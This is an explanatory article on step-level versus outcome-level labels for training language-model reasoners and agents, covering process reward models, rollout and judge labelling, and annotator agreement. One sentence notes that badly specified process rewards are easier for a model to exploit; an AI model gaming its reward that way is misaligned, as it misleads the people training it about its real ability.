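# Step-level and trajectory-level negative labels in training language-model reasoners and agents

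## What does each kind of negative label say about a failed attempt?

When a task takes several steps, such as a mathematics problem, a language model usually writes out its reasoning before it answers. A model can also work as an agent, using tools to search the web, edit files or run programs, and reading each result before it continues. Developers improve both kinds of work by having the model attempt many tasks and then training it on judgements of those attempts. Many of the attempts fail. A developer can give a failed attempt a trajectory-level label, which records only that it failed, or a step-level label, which marks the step where it went wrong. Step-level labels take more work because the developer has to go through the attempt to find that step.

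Outcome supervision trains a model on verdicts about whole attempts, and process supervision trains it on marks for individual steps. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) compares them to two ways of teaching algebra. A student who hears only that the final number is wrong cannot tell whether the mistake was in the formula, the addition or a minus sign, while a teacher who points to line 3 shows the student where it is. Researchers first developed step-level feedback mainly for mathematical reasoning. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), they now also apply it to agents that act over many turns.

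### A failed solution, line by line

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, an OpenAI study of step labels in mathematics, use the following problem to show what their annotators saw on screen. A fraction equals 2/5, and its denominator is 7 less than 3 times its numerator. What is the numerator? Suppose that a model answers in six lines:

1. Call the numerator x.
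2. The denominator is 3x − 7.
3. So x/(3x − 7) = 2/5.
4. Cross-multiplying gives 5x = 2(3x − 7).
5. So 5x = 6x − 7.
6. So x = 7.

The right answer is 14, since 14/35 = 2/5. The error is in line 5, where the model doubled 3x but not the 7; the line should read 5x = 6x − 14. Line 6 correctly solves the incorrect equation from line 5.

A trajectory is the whole record of an attempt, from the problem to the last line, and each line is a step. In an agent's trajectory, a step is one action and its result, such as a search and the page it returned. The model being trained is called the policy. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, a policy is a rule that gives a probability to every possible next move. For a language model, each move is a token. A rollout is one attempt, or one continuation of a partial attempt, that the trainer samples from the policy. Because sampling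 involves chance, the same policy may write 6x − 7 in one rollout and 6x − 14 in the next.

An outcome label marks the whole trajectory as a success or a failure. Here a program can assign it by comparing 7 with 14. From a failure label, the trainer learns that at least one of the six steps is wrong, but not which. There are 64 ways to mark six steps right or wrong, and the failure label rules out only the one in which all six are right.

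A step label marks one step as right or wrong, and a first-error label gives the position of the earliest wrong step. In a six-step attempt, a first-error label at step 5 also implies that steps 1 to 4, the correct prefix, are right. Only step 6 remains unknown, so two of the 64 possible combinations of right and wrong steps are left. Annotation schemes have different conventions for whether a valid deduction from a wrong step counts as wrong.

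Lightman and colleagues had their annotators stop at the first error, partly to keep the comparison between the two kinds of label straightforward. For a correct solution, both kinds then give the same information, that every step is right. For an incorrect one, both show that there is a mistake, and the step labels also show where the first one is. Stopping there also keeps the human labour comparable, because an annotator without an answer key has to look for the first mistake anyway to judge whether a solution is correct.

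The equivalence for correct solutions holds only if right answers come from right steps, and sometimes they do not. Xiao and Zhu give the example of 2x + 4 = 10, which a model might "solve" by halving 10 to get 5 and then subtracting 2. The answer, 3, is correct, but the reasoning is nonsense. A wrong step in a solution with a correct final answer is a trace error, and an outcome label based on the answer counts the whole solution as a success.

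A failed attempt usually contains some usable work that a failure label hides. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, examined 3,000 failed rollouts from the training of a reasoning model. In 88% of them, at least one step came before the first error, and on average the correct prefix made up 34% of the steps. The fraction example, with four good steps out of six, is above that average.

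### Four routes from label to training

A label changes nothing in a model until a trainer turns it into some kind of training signal. There are four main routes.

One way to use the labels is to train a second model, a reward model, to predict them. An outcome reward model (ORM) learns from outcome labels. In Lightman and colleagues' version, every token of a solution has the same training target, correct or incorrect, and the prediction at the last token is the solution's score. Nothing in the data singles out line 5, so the ORM has to learn from many solutions that half-finished multiplications tend to go with wrong answers. A process reward model (PRM) learns from step labels and predicts after each step whether that step is correct.

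To rank whole solutions, the trainer must combine a PRM's step scores into one number, and the choice of rule affects how much one bad step lowers it. Suppose a PRM gives steps 1 to 4 a probability of 0.95 each of being correct, and step 5 a probability of 0.05. Lightman and colleagues preferred the product, which is about 0.04 here. The minimum is 0.05. The average, another option that Xiao and Zhu list, is 0.77, which would largely hide the mistake. A working reward model of either type can pick the best of many candidate solutions or supply rewards for training the policy further.

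Reinforcement learning applies the label to the policy itself. The policy produces rollouts, each rollout receives a reward, and the algorithm makes the tokens in it more or less likely according to their advantage. The advantage measures how much better or worse than average an attempt, or a step, turned out to be. A positive value makes the tokens likelier and a negative value makes them less likely. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, the trainer samples a group of rollouts for the same problem and computes for each one:

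advantage = (its reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose two of eight rollouts on the fraction problem are right, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right rollout has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. With outcome labels alone, the −0.58 applies to every token of a failed solution, so training pushes down the true line "the denominator is 3x − 7" as hard as the faulty line 5. If the two successful rollouts contain the same true line, they push it back up. If all eight rollouts fail, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the policy learns nothing from the problem. *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) lists this as one of the two basic weaknesses of this kind of training.

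Step labels let the trainer treat different parts of one rollout differently. In a simple scheme that Xiao and Zhu describe, the policy receives a reward of 1 for each correct step until its first mistake, which brings a negative reward and ends generation.

A trainer can also build preference pairs, each made of two continuations of the same text, one preferred and one rejected. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way to use such pairs, raises the probability of the preferred continuation relative to the rejected one, measured against a reference copy of the model, and needs no separate reward model. With outcome labels, the shared text is just the problem, the preferred continuation is a complete correct solution, and the rejected continuation is the complete failed one, including lines 1 to 4. With a first-error label, the trainer can move those four lines into the shared text.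 The preferred continuation is then 5x = 6x − 14 and the rejected one is 5x = 6x − 7, so they differ in only one number.

The last option is a written critique. In the textbook's example, a model expands 2(y + 2) as 2y + 2. A second model, or the same one acting as a judge, writes that the step is incorrect, that the 2 multiplies both terms in the bracket, and that the result should be 2y + 4. The critique explains and corrects the error, whereas a first-error label only locates it. A trainer can put the critique after the failed solution and train the policy to write a better solution. *Learning from Failures* (2026) uses a related method, correction-oriented policy optimization, which trains a model to correct its own failed attempts without an outside critic.

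### How much information a failure carries

We can roughly compare the labels by how many bits of information they carry. An event of probability q carries −log₂ q bits, so less probable events carry more, and the result of a fair coin toss carries one bit. Suppose the trainer already knows that the solution failed and thinks the first error is equally likely to be in any of the six steps. A label that marks step 5 as the first error then adds log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits.

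The first-error label adds the most information on average when every step is equally likely to contain the first error. Models probably make mistakes more often when they expand a bracket than when they name a variable. If step 5 had a probability of one half beforehand and each of the other steps had one tenth, the label would add about 2.2 bits on average, and only 1 bit when the first error was at step 5.

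The amount of information in a failure label depends on how often the policy succeeds. The essay *bits per sample* states that a learner can get no more information from a right-or-wrong label than its prior uncertainty about the outcome. If the policy solves a task with probability p, a failure label carries −log₂(1 − p) bits. The table applies this to six-step solutions, again assuming that the first error is equally likely to fall on any step. The last two columns are averages over all attempts, including successful ones, and assume that correct answers come from correct steps.

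| Share of attempts that succeed | Bits in one failure label | Average bits per attempt from the outcome label | Average bits per attempt added by the first-error label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.32 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.29 |
| 10% | 0.15 | 0.47 | 2.33 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.08 | 2.56 |

A label that records only that an attempt failed carries a lot of information on an easy task, where failure is surprising, but almost none on a hard task, where the trainer expected it. Lightman and colleagues similarly argue that most solutions to hard problems contain an error somewhere, so one more negative outcome label adds little. Tasks quickly become hard in this sense as they get longer. A policy that gets each step right 95% of the time, independently of the others, completes six steps without error in 74% of attempts and sixty steps in about 5%.

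For agents, the label also carries little information relative to the length of the attempt. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, bases an estimate on tests of o3, an OpenAI model, on software tasks that take people about an hour and a half. The model succeeded on half of them and may have generated about a million tokens per attempt, a figure given only as a reasonable guess. A pass-or-fail label carries at most one bit, which it reaches at a 50% success rate, so training on tasks at this level would yield about one bit or less per million tokens generated. A first-error label on a 100-step attempt could add at most 6.6 bits, which is still very little for a million tokens.

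Such figures are upper bounds on how much information a label can convey, and they are a poor guide to how well training works. The essay *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) describes first accepting the bit-counting argument and then failing to reconcile it with the continued success of reinforcement learning on language models. The calculation also leaves out how hard a label is to obtain and the chance that it is wrong. Outcome rewards are easy to obtain wherever a program can check the answer. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that process rewards are harder to collect and, when badly specified, easier for a model to exploit.

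Only experiments can show whether locating an error is worth the extra effort, and they have to compare three things: sample efficiency, what the model learns, and how reliable the labels are. Sample efficiency is how much a model improves per labelled example. Lightman and colleagues tested it by training reward models on the same solutions with different labels. Two models with the same share of right answers can still differ in how sound their steps are and in what habits they have learned. A program rarely makes a mistake when it compares a final answer of 7 with one of 14, but the judgement that step 5 is the faulty one usually comes from a person or another model, and both make mistakes.

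## Who or what decides that a step is wrong?

Line 5 of the fraction solution is plainly wrong, but a trainer needs judgements like this for thousands of solutions. They can come from people, from a program that samples continuations and counts how many succeed, from a second model acting as a judge, or from a calculation based on outcome labels alone. These methods differ in cost and in what they count as an error, so two of them can work as intended and still mark different steps of the same attempt as wrong.

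### Human annotators

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind collected step labels for GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. Annotators saw the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first step with a "major mistake". A step counted as a major mistake if it contained incorrect information or had to be undone to reach the right solution. The second condition covers steps that contain no false statement but lead to a dead end.

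The researchers then labelled every step before the major mistake correct, and the mistake and every step after it incorrect. A PRM trained on these labels learns to predict whether the solution is sound so far, not whether the latest line follows from the previous one. Line 6 of the fraction solution would be labelled incorrect, although it follows from line 5.

Only 21 of 91 candidate annotators passed a test that required them to find the first major mistake in at least three of four solutions. The researchers later discarded the work of four of the 21, who disagreed too often with the other annotators. The remaining data covered 1,560 solutions to 530 problems, with 9,856 step labels. The researchers also asked annotators to correct the faulty step, but could not specify this task precisely enough. Some corrections followed the reference solution even where the model had taken a different,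 valid route. Error labels could also be unreliable. One annotator marked a solution wrong because it had a blank line before the final answer, though the researchers considered the solution correct.

Lightman and colleagues collected about eighty times as many labels. Their dataset, PRM800K, has roughly 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems. Before filtering, it had 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions. Annotators saw the final answer but no worked solution, so that they would not favour one method of reaching it.

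Each step received a positive, negative or neutral label. The paper's main text describes the neutral label as being for ambiguous steps, such as those that are subtly misleading or valid but a poor idea. But the annotators' instructions define a neutral step as reasonable, correct and easy to verify. A positive step also makes progress, and every other step is negative, so a correct step can be negative if its calculation is too hard to check. The trainer can decide later whether to count neutral steps as correct, as was done for the best-performing version of the PRM.

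In phase 1 of the collection, annotators labelled several alternative continuations at each step and could write their own if all of them were bad. This was slow, and many solutions got stuck in long runs of reasonable steps that made no progress. Phase 1 supplied only about 40,000 labels, or 5% of the total. In phase 2, annotators read complete solutions and stopped at the first negative step. This phase had ten rounds. Each round mostly used solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current best PRM, which was then retrained on the new labels. Only 13% of the phase 2 solutions ended correctly, compared with 85% in phase 1, yet 74% of the steps labelled in phase 2 were correct.

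A PRM trained on PRM800K learns nothing from line 6 of the fraction solution, because labelling ends at the first negative step. Under Uesato and colleagues' rule, line 6 is a second negative example.

### Sampled continuations

*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) labels steps without human annotators. It defines a step's quality as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To measure this, a language model called the completer finishes the solution several times from that step, and a program compares each final answer with the known one. The soft label is the share of continuations that end correctly. The hard label is "correct" if at least one continuation does, and "wrong" if none does.

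The table applies this to the fraction solution, with invented counts for eight continuations from the end of each line.

| Line | Is the line true? | Right answers out of 8 | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Call the numerator x | Yes | 7 | 0.88 | Correct |
| 2. The denominator is 3x − 7 | Yes | 7 | 0.88 | Correct |
| 3. x/(3x − 7) = 2/5 | Yes | 6 | 0.75 | Correct |
| 4. 5x = 2(3x − 7) | Yes | 6 | 0.75 | Correct |
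| 5. 5x = 6x − 7 | No | 1 | 0.13 | Correct |
| 6. x = 7 | No, but it follows from line 5 | 0 | 0 | Wrong |

Suppose one continuation from line 5 reaches x = 7, checks it, and corrects the multiplication because 7/14 is not 2/5. That recovery alone gives line 5 a hard label of "correct", even though the line is false, and moves the first labeled error to line 6.

A true step can also score badly. Suppose another solution to the same problem begins with "x = 2k and 3x − 7 = 5k, for some number k". This line is true and leads to the answer, since 6k − 7 = 5k gives k = 7 and x = 14. But a weak completer might stop at k = 7 and give 7 as the numerator. If it does so all eight times, the line is labeled "wrong".

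Sampling more continuations mislabels fewer true steps but more false ones. If each continuation succeeds independently with probability p, all N of them fail with probability (1 − p)^N. With eight continuations, a true step that the completer can finish only one time in ten gets the label "wrong" with probability 0.9⁸, or 43%. A false step with the same chance of recovery gets the label "correct" 57% of the time. With four continuations, the figures are 66% and 34%.

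A rollout label depends on the completer as well as on the step. Math-Shepherd compared rollout labels with hand labels on 160 GSM8K steps. With a 70-billion-parameter completer and four continuations per step, the hard labels were right 86% of the time. Accuracy fell with more continuations, which the paper attributes to wrong steps being labelled correct. Larger completers gave better labels, and completers that had not trained on the test questions gave worse ones.

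The method uses a lot of computation, but according to Math-Shepherd it still costs much less than human annotation. At eight continuations per line, a six-line solution needs 48. The paper's dataset covers about 440,000 solutions, so at six lines each it would take about 21 million continuations.

OmegaPRM, the method in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024), uses a binary search to reduce the number of continuations needed to find the first error. It samples continuations from the middle of a failed solution. If any of them succeeds, it looks for the first error in the second half, and otherwise in the first half. It keeps halving the remaining stretch until one step is left. With eight continuations per test, a 64-step solution needs six tests, or 48 continuations, instead of the 512 needed to test every step. OmegaPRM also stores the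 continuations and searches them for errors, which produces a tree of partial solutions with a success rate for each.

Binary search labels steps with less computation, but a step still counts as wrong only if the completer cannot recover from it. On the fraction solution, the program would test line 3, then line 5, and settle on line 6 because the completer recovered once. *MM-PRM* (2025), a study of mathematics problems that include images, calls this kind of tree search the most effective way to produce step labels at scale.

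### Model judges

A model judge examines the step itself and needs no continuations. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), Zhang, Zheng and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team gave a 72-billion-parameter model a problem and a solution divided into paragraphs. They instructed it to check the paragraphs in order, explain the first error, suggest a correction and stop. Human annotators followed a similar rule in phase 2 of PRM800K.

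The team compared PRMs trained on rollout, judge and human labels, using two tests. In the first, ProcessBench, a model has to find the first error in a solution or report that there is none. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the model's accuracy on flawed solutions and on correct ones. In the second test, the PRM picked one of eight solutions to each problem, and the team counted how often the chosen answer was right.

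| Source of the step labels | Training examples | Finding the first error (average F1) | Picking one of eight solutions (average accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Rollouts, the Qwen team's data | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Judge, same solutions as the row above | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People, PRM800K | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The PRM trained on human labels was the best at finding errors, even though it had the smallest dataset, while the one trained on the Qwen team's rollout labels was the best at picking answers. The differences in picking were small, and none of the four PRMs beat a majority vote among the eight answers, which reached 66.2%. This result may explain an apparent conflict with the Math-Shepherd researchers' finding that their automatic labels outperformed PRM800K. They had tested whether the PRM could pick solutions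 with the right final answer, and rollout labels measure progress towards reaching that answer.

Only the two middle rows isolate the effect of the label, because they use the same solutions. PRM800K's solutions are different and come from another model, so its lead may partly come from the data. Its labels also follow nearly the same definition of error as ProcessBench. Zhang and colleagues argue that a PRM trained on rollout labels is a value model, because it predicts whether an attempt will succeed rather than judging whether the current step is correct.

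The results on hard problems fit the explanation that correct steps get bad labels whenever the completer cannot finish the problem. The PRM trained on the Qwen team's rollouts accepted 91% of the fully correct solutions on the easy GSM8K problems, but only 54% on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems. The PRM trained on judge labels accepted 95% on Omni-MATH. The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd data also accepted 95% of the correct solutions there, but it located only 4% of the errors.

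The definitions differ even more clearly on solutions that reach the right answer through a wrong step. The Omni-MATH part of ProcessBench has 259 of these. The PRM trained on PRM800K located the error in 28% of them, and the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd data located it in 1%. If a completer can still get the right answer after a wrong step, rollout labels don't train the PRM to reject that step.

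The distinction also affects how a trainer should combine step scores. Multiplying them makes sense if each score is the probability that one step is correct. Rollout scores predict the same final result, so their product counts the same risk several times. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend using only the last score for PRMs trained on rollouts. Their results are mixed. With the PRM they trained on Math-Shepherd data, selecting answers by the last score gave the right answer 65.4% of the time, compared with 64.3% for the product, but the product did slightly better with two other rollout-trained PRMs.

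To get cleaner labels, the team combined rollouts with the judge. Their consensus filter kept a solution only if both methods put the first error at the same step. About 40% of the 860,000 examples survived, and a PRM trained on them found errors about as well as one trained on all the judge labels. The filter removes solutions in which the judge spots a false step but a continuation recovers from it. It also removes solutions in which the judge accepts a correct step but the completer fails to build on it. Labeling errors that both methods make at the same step stay in the data.

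The team also tested how many successful continuations a step should need to count as correct. Requiring more than one made the PRM worse on both tests, which suggests that rejecting correct steps did more harm than accepting some incorrect ones. The team then trained a 7-billion-parameter PRM using the filter and a threshold of one successful continuation. It reached an average F1 of 73.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 87.9 for OpenAI's o1-mini prompted directly as a judge.

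### Step scores from outcome labels alone

Trainers can also get step scores without labelling any steps. They start with two copies of a language model, keep one fixed as a reference, and train the other on outcome labels. The reward for a whole solution is defined as

reward = β × log(probability under the trained copy / probability under the reference copy)

where β is a constant that sets the scale. Training raises this reward for solutions labelled correct and lowers it for solutions labelled wrong. The probability of a solution is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each given the text before it. Its logarithm is therefore a sum, and the reward divides exactly into one score per step:

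score of step t = β × log(probability of step t under the trained copy / its probability under the reference copy)

Suppose β is 1 and the reference copy writes "5x = 6x − 7" after line 4 with 20% probability. If training on outcomes lowers this to 5%, the step's score is log(0.05/0.20), or −1.39. If the probability of the correct line, "5x = 6x − 14", rises from 60% to 75%, that line scores +0.22.

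These implicit scores are also predictions of the final result. If the ratio of the two probabilities for a complete solution is averaged over all the ways the reference copy might continue from line 5, the continuation probabilities cancel, leaving the ratio for lines 1 to 5. The sum of the scores up to line 5 is therefore a kind of average of the rewards ahead, weighted toward the best continuations. A false step can score well here too if the reference copy often recovers from it.

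The scores require no annotators or continuations, but they have been poor at locating errors. Zhang and colleagues tested two versions of EurusPRM, a 7-billion-parameter model built with this approach, which they credit to Yuan and colleagues (2024). The two versions had average F1 scores of 31.2 and 31.3 on ProcessBench, and even on GSM8K they accepted fewer than half of the correct solutions. However, they located about 20% of the trace errors on Omni-MATH, far more than the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd data. EurusPRM was trained on different data from the PRMs in the table, so its low scores may not be due to the method alone.

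### Four meanings of "the wrong step"

The procedures so far define a wrong step in at least two ways, as the first false statement or as a step that lowers the chance of success. Two other meanings matter for agents. One is the decisive error, the earliest step whose correction would probably have turned the failure into a success. The other is the step, possibly later, where the failure becomes visible, for example through an error message.

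In the fraction solution, line 5 is the first false statement, the step with the largest drop in the chance of success, and the decisive error. These three criteria can more easily identify different steps when an agent uses tools, because some false statements do no harm and an action can be a mistake without stating anything false. Suppose an employee asks an agent to add up the cost of all flights taken in March and enter the total in an expense sheet.

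1. The agent opens a folder and writes that it holds 12 invoices. It holds 13, but the agent overlooked only a hotel bill.
2. It decides to add up the amounts without its calculator tool.
3. It selects the flights paid for in March instead of the flights taken in March.
4. It adds the selected amounts correctly and enters the total.
5. It submits the sheet, gets an error message because the total differs from the travel agency's record, and gives up.

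| Meaning of "the wrong step" | Step in this attempt | How a trainer could find it |
|---|---|---|
| First false statement | 1 | A person or model judge checks the steps in order |
| Step that lowers the chance of success | 2, and more sharply 3 | Sampled continuations or implicit scores |
| Decisive error | 3 | Correct a step and run the rest again |
| Step where the failure becomes visible | 5 | An error message or a failed check |

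Step 2 was risky, but the agent happened to add correctly, so using the calculator would have produced the same wrong total. Only a different choice at step 3 would have made the attempt succeed.

An annotator who stops at the first false statement would mark the harmless miscount and leave the real cause unlabelled. Uesato and colleagues' definition of a major mistake covers both steps, because the miscount is incorrect information and the agent has to undo its choice of flights. Hard rollout labels could mark neither step as wrong. If one of eight continuations from step 3 corrects the confusion about dates and none from step 4 does, the first "wrong" label falls on step 4, where the agent added the numbers correctly.

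Finding the decisive error requires a controlled comparison. An agent that fails once may succeed on a second try by luck, so a success after correcting step 1 does not prove that the miscount mattered. The trainer has to run the agent several times from the same point, both with and without the correction, and compare the success rates.

### When an error shows up later than it starts

A forward checker judges each step by whether the problem and the earlier steps support it. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can flag the wrong step. In its example, a chain of reasoning about a ten-year-old boy with recent-onset diabetes commits in step 2 to a cause that the evidence does not support. Steps 3 and 4, which discuss genetic risk and immune cells, sound right. The first obvious falsehood appears in step 5, which mentions "furosemide-producing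 beta cells". Beta cells produce insulin, and furosemide is a drug. GoV, a forward checker, flagged step 5, although the error entered at step 2.

Wang and colleagues' method, PRO, also looks ahead. A language model checks whether each step follows from what came before and whether it can support the next step. When a step passes the first check but fails the second, PRO splits that part of the reasoning into smaller pieces and checks it again. It then lists up to five steps where the error may have started, rewrites each one, and checks whether the inconsistency disappears. In the diabetes example, PRO correctly chose step 2.

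The researchers tested PRO on 450 medical reasoning chains, half of them with an inserted error. With a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, PRO located 40% of the errors, compared with 28% for GoV. PRO also raised more false alarms, accepting 71% of the correct chains, compared with 82% for GoV. On the GSM8K part of ProcessBench, the gain in errors located ranged from zero to about six percentage points across four models. In an arithmetic task, PRO scored slightly below GoV on the shortest problems but about ten points above it on the longest (56.5% versus 46.6%), as one would expect if errors propagate further in longer chains.

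Inserted errors are convenient for testing because their starting point is known, but they may be easier or harder to trace than a model's own mistakes. PRO's rewriting check also tests only whether neighbouring steps fit together again. Wang and colleagues do not run the corrected attempt to its end, so PRO can trace an error to its source but does not show that correcting it would have changed the outcome.

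## How often do annotators agree on which step is wrong?

Annotators need to know whether to mark the first false statement, the decisive error or some other kind of wrong step. Even with a shared definition, two annotators may mark different steps in the same attempt. Researchers measure how often this happens by having several annotators label the same attempts and comparing the results.

### Agreement beyond chance

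The simplest measure is the share of cases in which two annotators give the same label. It can mislead, because people who label at random also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two annotators would agree if each kept their usual mix of labels but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement equal to chance. Fleiss' kappa applies the same idea to three or more annotators.

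Uesato and colleagues gave a fifth of the grade-school math solutions in their training data to two annotators and compared where each placed the first wrong step. The two agreed 92% of the time, with a kappa of 0.915. The two figures are nearly the same because chance agreement is low when there are many steps to choose from.

The second question was whether a solution with a correct final answer was sound throughout. The annotators agreed 87% of the time, only five points less, but kappa was just 0.34. Most of these solutions were sound, so two people who mostly answered "sound" would often agree without reading anything. The formula gives a kappa of 0.34 when chance agreement is about 80%:

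(0.87 − 0.803) / (1 − 0.803) ≈ 0.34

If each annotator calls about 89% of the solutions sound, they would agree about 80% of the time by chance (0.89² + 0.11² ≈ 0.80). Out of 200 solutions, each would then call 22 flawed. To agree 87% of the time, they would have to call the same 9 solutions flawed and disagree about 26 others. So when one annotator called a solution flawed, the other would do the same only about 40% of the time. If each annotator had called half the solutions flawed, the same 87% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.74.

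Results for individual models show the same problem. For the model with the fewest trace errors, the annotators found a wrong step in 3.4% of the correct-answer solutions on average. The figure was 6.8% counting solutions where either annotator found an error, and zero counting only those where both did. Uesato and colleagues explain that a solution with a wrong answer often has a fairly clear-cut mistake, while errors in solutions with correct answers can be more subtle.

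The 0.915 comes from annotators who had all passed the screening test, and it excludes four whom the researchers removed for agreeing with the others less than 75% of the time. The researchers measured agreement on the same solutions they had used to decide whom to remove, which they acknowledge makes the figure slightly too high.

Lightman and colleagues also used a 75% threshold, but it measured labellers' agreement with the researchers, not with each other. Before the second phase of PRM800K, each labeller answered 30 test questions for which the researchers had already marked the steps that could reasonably count as incorrect, and had to match these judgements at least 75% of the time. If two labellers each match the researchers on 75% of questions and make mistakes independently, both match them on only 56%. The researchers also added 10 to 20 further test problems to each round of labelling,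 removed people whose work got worse, and wrote teaching material on common mistakes.

For ProcessBench, which tests whether models can find errors in mathematical solutions, three experts first labelled each solution. If they disagreed, more joined, up to five in total, until three gave the same answer. The researchers discarded solutions on which no three agreed. The benchmark therefore includes only errors that experts can agree about, which may be easier to locate than errors in general.

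### Physics solutions

Agreement on the exact step was much lower in a study of harder questions. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected model-written solutions to physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions in many subjects, for *The Answer Is Not the Argument*. They defined the first error as the earliest numbered step that contains a false claim about the problem, the physics or mathematics, or the solution's earlier reasoning.

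In a pilot study, the lead author labelled nine solutions to serve as worked examples and recorded a training video. Six annotators then independently labelled 18 other solutions. The table gives the average agreement between pairs of annotators, not corrected for chance.

| Question | Agreement between pairs |
|---|---|
| Is the final answer correct? | 93.0% |
| Does the solution contain an error? | 85.9% |
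| Which step is the first error? | 43.4% |
| Which step, if a difference of one step counts as agreement? | 64.3% |

Annotators usually agreed on whether a solution contained an error, but they chose the same step less than half the time. The pilot also asked them to rate each solution's coherence, and 92.2% of the ratings were identical. The high agreement was almost useless because the rating barely distinguished one solution from another, and the researchers dropped the question.

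In the main study, three models wrote 237 solutions to 79 questions, and physicists labelled 174 of these solutions. Separately, two language models labelled all 237 through a debate. Claude Opus 4.8 proposed a label, GPT-5.5 argued against it and Claude replied. GPT-5.5 also annotated each solution independently, and Claude gave a final verdict after seeing the debate and that annotation.

The physicists and the models agreed on the final answer in 95.6% of cases and on whether there was an error in 79.3%. When both named a faulty step, they named the same one 51.4% of the time. Random choices would have matched 15.1% of the time, and these two rates give a kappa of about 0.43.

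The lead author then settled the disagreements, which affected 42 solutions, without seeing which side had proposed which label. These were 16 of the 24 solutions with a correct answer and a wrong step, and 26 of the other 213. Like Uesato and colleagues' low kappa, this suggests that annotators find it harder to agree on errors when the answer is correct.

### Agent runs

Most of the agent studies look for the decisive error instead of the first false statement. They take their definition of it from Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed agent runs on general tasks such as web browsing. Annotators usually identify the decisive error from the record, without rerunning the agent.

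*TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) applied the definition to 400 customer-service runs and 110 coding runs. Three trained annotators labelled each run. Fleiss' kappa was 0.91 on the customer-service runs, which averaged 29 steps, and 0.674 on the coding runs, which averaged 120.

The coding figure leaves out the runs with the most disagreement. Qi and colleagues kept only the 86 of 110 coding runs on which at least two of the three annotators chose the same step. Pairs of annotators agreed 66.7% of the time on those 86. No two annotators agreed on the other 24, so agreement over all 110 runs was about 52%. The reported kappa is also slightly higher than the raw agreement. Kappa cannot exceed the raw agreement from which it is calculated, so either at least one of the two values is slightly wrong or they cover different sets of runs.

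The annotators could also all read the same suggestions before choosing, because three language models had each proposed a decisive error for every run. Depending on the model, the proposals matched the final labels in 53% to 77% of the customer-service runs and 31% to 56% of the coding runs. No single model determined the labels, but the shared suggestions may have led annotators to agree more often than they would have without them.

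The same team also asked three annotators to mark every local error in 50 failed runs from two older benchmarks, whether or not it affected the outcome. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.538. It fell to 0.378 when they had to say whether each error was later repaired, persisted to the end or did no harm. This suggests that people find it difficult to trace an error's consequences from the record of a run alone, as the definition of a decisive error requires them to do.

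Wang, Xie and Huo (2026), in *TrajAudit*, applied the Who&When definition to 102 failed coding runs. Two annotators, each with three years of software development experience, labelled every run and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.78 before discussing their differences. A third expert settled the remaining disagreements. These runs were easier to label than an ordinary sample. The researchers had excluded tasks with ambiguous descriptions and tests of unstated requirements. They then cut the sample from 364 runs to 102 by keeping only those with exactly one failing test, because several failing tests may have several causes.

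Wang and colleagues also tested the labels on 30 of the runs. Annotators replaced the labelled step with a corrected one and let the agent continue. It succeeded all 30 times, which luck alone is unlikely to explain. The test shows that correcting the labelled step was enough to rescue the attempt, but not that this was the earliest step at which a correction would have worked.

For *CodeTracer* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026), the researchers did the labelling themselves, working backwards from the failing test. They found the step that produced the failure, then the earlier decision that led to that step, and continued until they reached the earliest decision responsible. Two people independently labelled a random 15% of the runs, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.73. Each annotator handled all the attempts at a given task and had the reference solution, so they knew the tasks well.

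Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-Recovery*, relied less on human judgement to find the error. They studied agents that operate desktop applications and recorded the correct value at every stage of each task. A program compared each failed run with this record to find the root cause, and human annotators checked the result. The root cause was the earliest action that the agent did not undo and without which it could still have completed the task. In 78% of the failures, the error became visible at least three steps after the root cause, and the median delay was 17 steps. An annotator without the record would have had to trace the error back through those steps.

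The table below lists the agreement figures for the position of the wrong step.

| Study and material | Annotators | Step they looked for | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues, grade-school mathematics | Two per solution, from a screened group | First major mistake | 92%, kappa 0.915 |
| Yeadon and colleagues, physics pilot | Six per solution | First false claim | 43% |
| Yeadon and colleagues, main physics study | Physicists compared with a debate between two models | First false claim | 51% |
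| Qi and colleagues, customer service | Three per run, with model suggestions | Decisive error | 91%, kappa 0.91 |
| Qi and colleagues, coding | Three per run, with model suggestions; no-majority runs excluded | Decisive error | 67%, kappa 0.674 |
| Wang and colleagues, coding with one failing test | Two developers | Decisive error | Kappa 0.78 |
| Li and colleagues, coding and terminal tasks | Two of the researchers, on 15% of runs | Start of the chain leading to the failure | Kappa 0.73 |

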